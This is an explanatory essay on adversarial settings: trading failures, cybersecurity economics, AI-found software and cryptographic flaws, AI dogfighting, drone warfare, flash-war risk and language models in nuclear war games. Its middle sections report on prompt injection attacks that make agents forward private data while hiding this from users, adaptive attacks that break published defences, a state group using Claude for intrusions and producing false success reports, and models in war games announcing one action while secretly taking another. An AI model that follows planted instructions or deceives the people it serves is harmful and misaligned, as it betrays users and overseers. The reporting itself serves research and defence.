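The strongest evidence for reading Knight's loss as a failure of control is that simple safeguards could have prevented it, without Knight having to outwit anyone. The SEC thought that having a second person check the installation could have averted the whole event. Knight's existing $2 million limit might have done nearly as well if it had triggered an automatic stop. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so such a stop would probably have acted within seconds of the market's opening.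 Regulators had already introduced a rule requiring brokers to control risks of this kind.

The same fault would have been more dangerous if an outsider had discovered it first. Between 27 July and 1 August, the old code was on one server and would have run if the right kind of order arrived. Someone who knew this could have posted shares for sale at high prices and then sent the order that made Knight buy them. They could also have kept the purchases small enough to escape attention and repeated the scheme the next day.

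## Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Knight Capital's old code did its damage before any outsider found it. In cybersecurity, criminals, spies and hired testers all search other organisations' computers for such flaws. Many security professionals regard their work as unforgiving for this reason, since they have to protect every way in and an attacker needs only one.

### One open entrance or six unseen steps

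Suppose a company's network has 100 entrances, such as servers, staff accounts and links to suppliers, and each has an independent 99% chance of being secure. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and an attacker who can try them all will find any open entrance. To cut that chance to 1%, the company would have to raise each entrance's chance of being secure to 99.99%.

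*Five Lies & a Truth*, a talk for security professionals, objects that this argument covers only the moment of entry. An attacker who wants to steal a customer database usually has to get in, look round, gain wider access, reach the right machine, gather the data and send it out. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) reversed the argument, since a defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to start responding.

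If the defender has an independent 30% chance of noticing each of those six steps, the intruder has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of finishing unnoticed. A small increase in the chance of noticing each step makes a much larger difference when an intrusion has many steps than when it has one.

| Chance of noticing each step | Unnoticed after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 6 steps | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
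| 10% | 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Bejtlich adds that people become more likely to notice an intrusion as it spreads to more machines. But the security team often doesn't own those machines and may not be able to see what happens on them.

The reply is limited because the 12% assumes that each step gives the defender a fresh chance to notice the intruder. If there is instead a 30% chance that the company watches its network properly and a 70% chance that it doesn't watch at all, the intruder gets through all six steps unnoticed 70% of the time. Even if the chances are independent, the sixth step may be the theft itself, when detection may come too late. With only five useful chances to detect the intruder, the intruder succeeds about 17% of the time. An intruder who loses nothing by being caught can also try again. Ten independent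 attempts at 12% give a 71% chance of at least one success, although the company will probably watch more closely after catching earlier attempts.

So the reply applies best to a long intrusion into a monitored network by an intruder who has something to lose. The one-entrance argument is closer to the truth when a single step does the harm or when the attacker can do all the searching in private.

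### Attackers who can go elsewhere

A thief who meets strong defences can move to a weaker target and steal the same amount, whereas a Go player can't switch to a weaker opponent in the middle of a game. Suppose an attempted intrusion costs £20,000 in time and tools, brings in £100,000 if it succeeds, and fails if the target notices any of its six steps. The attacker can expect to lose about £8,000 per attempt against a company that notices each step with a probability of 0.3, but to gain about £33,000 against a neighbour that notices each step with a probability of 0.1.

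The attacker and the well-defended company are then both better off without an attack, so the contest is not purely zero-sum, even though the attacker would still like to find a flaw. The sums at stake also differ, since a theft that earns the thief £100,000 might cost the company £1 million in repairs and lost business.

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* describes how researchers came to analyze security as a strategic contest that depends on each side's incentives, and how useful this approach has been for understanding criminals who attack for profit. An article from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, concludes that anything that makes an attack more burdensome helps, and notes that victims rarely lose everything. But control of a particular machine is closer to all-or-nothing, because an intruder who can change anything on it has taken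 it from its owner.

The neighbour gains nothing from the first company's defences and may suffer more attacks because of them. Some attackers, such as a spy agency that wants a particular ministry's files, can't switch to an easier target, so the ministry's position is much more like a Go player's.

### AI makes attacks and repairs cheaper

This deterrence weakens when attacks become cheaper. If AI cut the cost of the attempt above from £20,000 to £1,000, even the well-defended company would be worth attacking, for an expected gain of about £11,000. In the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says that AI already makes attacks far easier to launch and is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

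The public evidence on AI-assisted intrusions comes largely from companies that sell AI or security. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and the model's output sometimes included false reports of success. A year later, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues report, Google said that criminals were using language models and agents to study software makers' security patches and learn which flaws they fix. This can help attackers break into systems where the patches haven't been installed.

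Defenders have better measurements, thanks to a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 according to the academic analysis *SoK* (2026), teams built systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real software without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted new flaws in programs totalling 54 million lines of code. A flaw counted as found if any team's system found it.

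DARPA reports that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. The percentages fit a total of 63, the figure given in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, an announcement by ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the contest. DARPA staff gave the total as 70 in a published conversation. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. On average, a successful task took 45 minutes and cost about $152.

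If an attacker needs only one entrance, the nine planted flaws that every system missed matter more than the 54 that at least one system found, though an attacker with similar tools might well have missed those nine too. The defender benefits most from being able to run the tools first, on the full source code, and to keep running them. The seven finalists went on to do this for bonus payments, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws in important software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

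By autumn 2026, AI-assisted searches were finding flaws in software that much of the internet depends on. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and another in Java, which many large companies use. Each led to urgent calls to install a patch. Finding flaws has become so easy that most of the effort now goes into checking reports, writing patches and installing them.

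### HAWK, a design that one flaw ended

Most software flaws are coding mistakes, which a patch can remove. A flaw in a cryptographic design is more serious because every correct implementation has it. HAWK was a design for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers intended it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, which could break most signature methods in use today if they become powerful enough.

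NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK as a future standard. On 14 May, after 18 months of evaluation, it announced that HAWK had reached the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a cryptographer's slides on the case, NIST chose HAWK for its strong performance and simple arithmetic, and encouraged further study of its security.

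On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. Several copies of the model Claude Mythos Preview worked on the attack together, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

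The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key length, but HAWK would then have lost the efficiency that made it attractive. They withdrew it the next day.

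In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks that only a modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. The model therefore finished a job that people had largely prepared. Its success is better evidence of how close HAWK still was to a successful attack after all that review than of the model's originality.

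The intruder's dilemma did not protect HAWK, because anyone could study the published design in private for as long as they liked without setting off an alarm, much as KataGo's attackers practised against a frozen copy. The failure did little harm because nobody was relying on HAWK yet. Anthropic told the designers in June, before publishing, and they lost mostly their work and a place in a competition. If the same flaw had surfaced ten years after HAWK became a standard, organisations would have had to replace keys and software in a vast number of devices while attackers were forging signatures. NIST holds its competitions in public so that people will find flaws early. In an earlier one, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

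People still have to check what the models find. The attack on HAWK can be run on a computer, so confirming it was fairly easy. Anthropic also used the model to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The model found that attack in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

### AI agents as targets

AI agents have given attackers a new way to break into systems. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions as if they came from its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email that tells an agent to forward private messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, without choosing a particular victim, and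 affect every agent that follows its instructions.

An agent that reads private data and can also send messages may do serious harm with a single mistake. An attack through such an agent takes one or two steps instead of six, so the defender has fewer chances to stop it, and each step looks like the agent's ordinary work.

Two large public contests have measured how often such attacks succeed. The security company Gray Swan ran both with support from government institutes and AI companies, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Text planted in outside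 material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for requests typed directly to the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later contest, which covered only planted text and set attackers a harder task. They had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then give its user a final answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and against Opus in 13.

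Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. A real attacker would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as upper limits for attacks limited to a single exchange with the agent. But they didn't test attacks that unfold over several exchanges, and an agent at work may read thousands of outside documents a day. Successful attacks on each model also accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

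More capable models were not reliably harder to attack in either contest. In the later one, models that scored higher on a difficult science test were slightly harder to attack, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Kimi K2, although the two models had nearly the same science score. The maker's training methods seemed to matter more than the model's general ability.

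Dziemian and colleagues also tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker who breaks the most robust model can often reuse the method. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded against Opus. Practising on an open system before attacking a closed one, which the Go researchers warned about, may therefore fail when the closed system is much more robust.

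### What happens when attackers adapt

Nearly all of these rates count single attempts, and an attacker who can try repeatedly does better. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan test got past Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on the first try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The attacks must therefore have worked much better in some situations than in others, and in some they failed even after 100 tries.

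An attacker can also study the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. Most had let through almost no attacks in their inventors' own tests, but those tests mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or automatic methods that ignored the defence. The researchers instead tuned several automatic search methods to each defence and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that make the user's real request more prominent had stopped about 99% of the attacks on a standard list, but over 95% of the adapted attacks succeeded against them.

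Part of that gap arises because the test favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, so they gave the attacker a great deal of computing power, and they did not measure how much effort it took. They also tested each defence separately, while companies can combine several. But a defence that fails against someone who has read about it offers little protection once its design is public. KataGo's defences failed against new attackers in much the same way.

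Newer models resist known attacks much better. In Anthropic's September 2026 results for a Gray Swan test with 1,804 attacks taken from public contests, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5, released earlier in the year. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. In a separate test of web-browsing agents, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios when all its safeguards were on. However, those browser attacks had been developed against an older Claude model and not adapted to the new one.

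The results are very different against an attacker that improves through training. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. Each version had 200 tries per scenario. The safeguards in the table check for planted instructions before the model acts on what it has read.

| Model | Successful tries, earlier attacker | Successful tries, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, safeguards on | Scenarios broken at least once, safeguards on |
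|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5's resistance rate fell from 97% to 9% because the attacker improved, with no change to the model. Anthropic calls the conditions highly permissive, since the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and 200 attempts in a row might attract attention. The safeguards still blocked a large share of the attempts, but in most scenarios at least one of the 200 succeeded. One success may be enough for an attacker who wants to delete data or send it to a stranger.

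The result for Fable 5.1 also illustrates the one-entrance argument, because a precaution against one kind of misuse had opened a weaker way into the system. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger attacker's test, all the successful attacks went through that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The filter determined which requests each model answered, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

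OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Later figures are consistent with that. Casual and old attacks now fail nearly every time against the best-protected agents, but a determined attacker who can practise on the target still gets through.

### Outages that nobody attacked anyone to cause

Defensive measures can fail without an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its protective software on customers' Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20, and a faulty checking tool had let the update through. Because the software runs deep inside the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

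CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. As at Knight Capital, the error spread faster than anyone could react. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

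A run of failures in November 2026 had more varied causes, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues list the main ones. Microsoft traced the 11 November failure of its email and office services to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and an internal update interrupted some of Apple's services the next day. The American government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused any of these outages. Attackers breached an unclassified CIA system at around the same time, in a separate event.

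On 17 November an internal network that carries classified messages went down at the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States. The agency said this happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that staff had been installing fixes after the previous month's warning about PHP, and some systems did not come back up as expected. AI had helped find the PHP flaws, so by Clayton's account a discovery meant to keep attackers out contributed to an outage that involved no attacker.

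Hurrying may still have been right. Suppose a rushed patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage that costs £200,000, and five days of testing would reduce that chance to 1%. Suppose also that an unpatched company has a 1% chance each day of an attack that costs £1 million. Rushing has an expected cost of £10,000. Waiting has an expected cost of about £51,000, nearly all of it from the risk of attack, so the company should rush. If the daily risk of attack were 0.1%, waiting would cost about £7,000 and the company should finish its tests.

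As AI helps attackers work out more quickly what a patch repairs, each day of delay in installing it becomes riskier, and more companies will have reason to install patches quickly. They will then suffer more outages from bad patches, including companies that nobody would have attacked.

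## Errors and opponents in military conflict

In war, an enemy searches for errors, as an opponent does in Go, and a single error can kill. The resemblance to Go is strongest in a single engagement, such as a fight between two aircraft. It is weaker in a campaign lasting months, because each side can recover from lost engagements and change its methods. A crisis between states bears little resemblance to Go, because both sides usually prefer a settlement to a war.

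### AI pilots in simulated and real dogfights

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reported that the pilot, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign Banger, never fired a shot.

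Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), whose program came second and also beat a human pilot 5–0, describe the simulator in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Each program could adjust its controls 50 times a second and received its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. An aircraft did damage, without firing bullets, whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. The damage per second was greatest at 500 feet and fell steadily to zero at 3,000. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

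These rules favoured a program that could aim precisely and react at once. A real pilot has to find the opponent by eye or with imperfect sensors, and real bullets take time to reach their target and eventually run out. Heron's program often won by flying straight at its opponent and shooting, which GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech, describes as difficult and unusual for fighter pilots. Banger also had to fight in virtual reality, which pilots don't normally train in, according to GTRI. The program had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training, according to The Washington Times (2024), and mid-air collisions in the simulator put no one in danger.

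Five fights are also very little evidence of how exploitable Heron's program was. It had shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times, but those opponents were not built specifically to beat it. Banger had watched the earlier fights and tried evasive flying, which kept him alive longer, but he had only five tries, while KataGo's attacker had about a million. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a co-founder of Shield AI, which had bought Heron, as saying in 2024 that the company's AI pilot won 99.9% of engagements. That figure is also an average, and KataGo too beat nearly everyone before somebody trained an opponent against it.

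AI pilots have since flown real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, a modified F-16 called the X-62A made 21 test flights under AI control, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its software. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. TWZ reports that software limits guarded against collisions and other dangerous actions, and that the program broke none of the training rules. Human pilots sat in the X-62A in case the AI went wrong. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials refused to say who had won but admitted that gaps remained between simulation and real flight.

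*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A's tests had left out, including real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Engineers have begun to add real-world sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. In July DARPA (2026) announced AI-controlled flights of a standard F-16 fitted with a switch that returns control to the pilot.

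By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* names combat beyond visual range as the next step. At that range, each side may detect the other only as an uncertain sensor reading, which the enemy will try to fake or erase. James Valpiani, then the DARPA manager in charge, said many hard questions remained about how far people could trust combat AI in such conditions.

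### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Most AI in combat today steers small attack drones, which are much cheaper than fighter jets. In Ukraine, a pilot on the ground guides these drones into a target by watching video from an onboard camera. If a jammer drowns out the radio signal, the pilot loses control, often in the last seconds of the flight. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to the target and finishes the flight without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

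In a single engagement, an error has much worse consequences for one side than for the other. An attacker whose drone misses loses a few hundred dollars and can send another, but the crew of the targeted vehicle has to survive every attack. If each drone has an independent 15% chance of hitting, ten drones have an 80% chance of at least one hit.

Over a campaign, neither side's methods stay effective for long. Daniel Patt, a defence analyst, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in March 2024 that about 70% of Excalibur satellite-guided shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted. Later exchanges followed the same course:

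| When | New method | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | In the Kursk region, Russian units attacked supply roads with drones steered through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect | Ukrainian troops hung nets over roads and fielded cable-guided drones of their own |
| Summer and autumn 2025 | Russia sent long-range Shahed-type drones in huge numbers, more than 800 in one night in September | Ukraine built small interceptor drones that cost far less than an air-defence missile |
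| Late 2025 | Russia used faster, jet-powered versions, and in December Ukrainians found a Shahed carrying an air-to-air missile | Ukraine worked on faster interceptors |
| Early 2026 | Russian forces put Starlink satellite terminals on drones to steer them despite jamming | In February SpaceX, which runs Starlink, cut off terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list |

Both sides keep changing, unlike the frozen copy of KataGo that attackers could practise against for as long as they liked, so what matters is how quickly each side updates. Suppose an enemy needs six weeks to counter each version of a weapon's software. If the owner updates the software every 26 weeks, it works as intended only 23% of the time. Updating every eight weeks raises that to 75%, even if no single version is any better.

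A campaign is also an open-world domain. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, had them driven close to air bases deep inside Russia and launched them at parked bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Even a defender who had mastered every known defence against drones launched from across the border would have been unprepared for this attack. Russia kept fighting after the loss, as Ukraine had after many of its own. A country with reserves of people, money and equipment can survive many errors, whereas a Go player who loses one large group often has to resign.

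### Why both sides lose by fighting

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most conflicts are bargaining situations. Two enemies may dispute a border and still share an interest in sparing each other's cities. Schelling considered completely opposed interests a special case that hardly arises even in war, unless one side aims to exterminate the other.

James Fearon, a political scientist, made the argument precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war with a probability of 60%, and fighting would cost A 10 and B 15. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 75 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the costs are c_A and c_B, with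 everything measured as a share of the prize, both sides should accept any division in which

p − c_A ≤ A's share ≤ p + c_B

The range of deals that both states prefer to war is c_A + c_B wide, the sum of their losses from fighting, so such a deal always exists if fighting causes any loss. The contest is not zero-sum, because the two states' payoffs add up to 100 if they settle and 75 if they fight.

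One reason Fearon gives for why wars happen is that states misjudge each other and have a motive to bluff. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks A has only 40%, A won't accept less than 70 and B won't give up more than 55. They could find a deal by honestly comparing their forces, but each gains by looking stronger than it is. Another reason is that a state can't always bind itself to a promise. If A's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year, A will then refuse anything below 80, which leaves B with at most 20. B can expect 25 by fighting now, and has little reason to trust a promise from A to be generous later. Fearon also considers prizes that can't be divided, but thinks states can usually get around this, for instance by paying compensation.

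An opponent in a crisis wants you to make some errors but not others, whereas a Go player welcomes any blunder by the other side. B would be glad if A overestimated B's army, but not if A wrongly concluded that B was about to attack, because A might then attack first.

The bargaining view explains the choice between war and peace better than it explains what happens during the fighting. Two platoons fighting over a hill are in a nearly zero-sum contest even if their governments are not. Leaders also don't always suffer the losses that Fearon's formula assigns to the state. A ruler who expects to lose power after a humiliating compromise may prefer a war that makes the country poorer.

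### Three errors made under pressure

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and some reported it descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer records showed it climbing. The Navy's investigation attributed the misreading largely to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

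Holding fire was also dangerous. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Suppose that firing at an airliner kills 290 people and failing to fire at an attacker kills 37. Firing then saves lives on average only if the probability that the aircraft is attacking exceeds 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or about 89%. A captain who considers only deaths among the ship's own crew would fire at a much lower probability.

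American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars, and that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots dealt with only nine missile attacks. A system that mistook one in 1,000 of those flights for a missile would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so a crew that believed every alarm would be wrong 82% of the time.

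Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not much trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings. It is uncertain how close this came to war, because Petrov's superiors would have decided whether to retaliate.

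No enemy deliberately caused any of these errors. The Iranian airliner was on a scheduled flight, the Patriots hit their own side, and sunlight set off the Soviet alarm. But waiting to check was dangerous because an enemy might attack at any moment. An optimizing opponent can therefore make a domain less forgiving by giving people a reason to hurry, even if it finds no weakness. It can also exploit their caution, for example by flying attackers along airline routes once it knows the other side will hesitate to fire.

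### Could there be a flash war?

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), fears that automation will take away the few minutes Petrov had. A summary of his argument published by CNAS (2018) compares automated weapons with the trading programs behind flash crashes. Each military wants to react faster than its rivals, so it hands more decisions to machines. Neither side can test its machines against the other's, because both keep them secret. When the machines meet, they may respond to each other in ways neither side intended, and the fighting could escalate before people can intervene. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre also asked how to end a war that is happening at superhuman speeds.

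The analogy holds only if something in war moves as fast as a trading program. Cyberattacks and jamming do, but most weapons take time to reach their targets. A missile flying at 3,000 kilometres an hour takes two minutes to cover 100 kilometres. In the 13 minutes between the start of the fund's sale and the pause on 6 May 2010, two batteries that far apart could fire about six salvos between them, each in reply to the last. That is much slower than trading on a stock exchange, but six salvos could still be more than any government had meant to fire.

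How strongly each machine reacts matters more than how fast it reacts. If every strike sets off κ strikes in reply on average, the total is the first strike divided by 1 − κ, the same formula as for savings agents whose sales trigger more sales. With κ at 0.5, the exchange stops by itself once the total reaches twice the first strike. With κ at 1 or more, it continues until somebody intervenes or the weapons run out. A navy can keep κ low, however fast its guns are, by letting them shoot down incoming missiles automatically but requiring an officer's approval before they fire at the ships that launched the missiles.

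Wars also lack several things that helped to contain the flash crash. A stock exchange can halt all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards. CNAS notes that battlefields have no such circuit breakers, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law urges military leaders to learn from how financial regulators responded to the crash. Copying the regulators is difficult because a country that pauses alone may be attacked while it waits, and nobody can undo a strike that has killed people. Low prices also attracted buyers who made money by ending the crash, but few outsiders stand to profit from intervening between two armies. SpaceX's decision on Starlink shows that a third party can sometimes disable weapons in a war, but SpaceX disabled only one side's, after weeks of complaints.

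One restraint on war is that both governments would usually prefer to stop. Traders in a falling market each have a reason to sell before the others do, whereas neither state in Fearon's example gains from an accidental war. But Schelling also argued that a threat is more convincing when the side making it has limited its own ability to back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports experimental findings by Schwartz and Horowitz that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. A state might therefore deliberately remove people's ability to stop a war.

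No flash war has happened, so the argument rests on analogy. The argument is most convincing for a short, unintended clash between automated defences already facing each other. A full war that begins and escalates entirely without human involvement is much harder to imagine, because somebody would first have to give machines authority over the larger weapons.

### Data, goals and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that machines are unsuited to most of the important decisions in war. They treat AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions. A prediction helps someone decide only if it rests on good data and the person knows what they want, which Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment. AI works well where both conditions hold, as in forecasting when an engine will need repair. Where the data are good but people disagree about the goal, people should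 decide but can use machine predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay worry especially about cases where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because commanders are then tempted to automate too early.

Wars lack the perfect data and single goal that the AlphaDogfight simulator supplied. Past wars are few and unlike the next one, and the enemy hides and fakes evidence. A government may also not know whether it wants to win a province or just end the fighting. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make human judgment more important, and also a more attractive target for the enemy.

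One reply is that the data have improved. By the end of 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of battlefield drone video, which developers can use to train programs to recognise vehicles and people. This helps a great deal in an engagement, because tanks look much the same after the enemy changes its jamming frequencies. It helps much less in judging what an enemy government will do next. Another reply is that Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models became widely used. These models can discuss situations that have no close precedent and weigh goals stated in ordinary words. War games can begin to test whether they weigh those goals sensibly.

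Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has raised the possibility that an enemy whose machines decide faster but badly could force others to automate too. Scharre often repeats this point. So even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right about what machines do well, they may be wrong about what armies will use them for.

### Language models in nuclear war games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of these options but not their ranking. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally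 replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told.

Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. The columns on nuclear weapons in this table give the share of each model's games in which it went at least that far:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
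|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

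GPT-5.2's games show that exploiting an opponent's habits can be risky. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was reliably restrained, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline approaching, it behaved the same way for most of the game and then attacked. In one such game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted only a threat and lost on that turn. Gemini had chosen a good reply to GPT-5.2's usual behaviour, but that behaviour had just changed.

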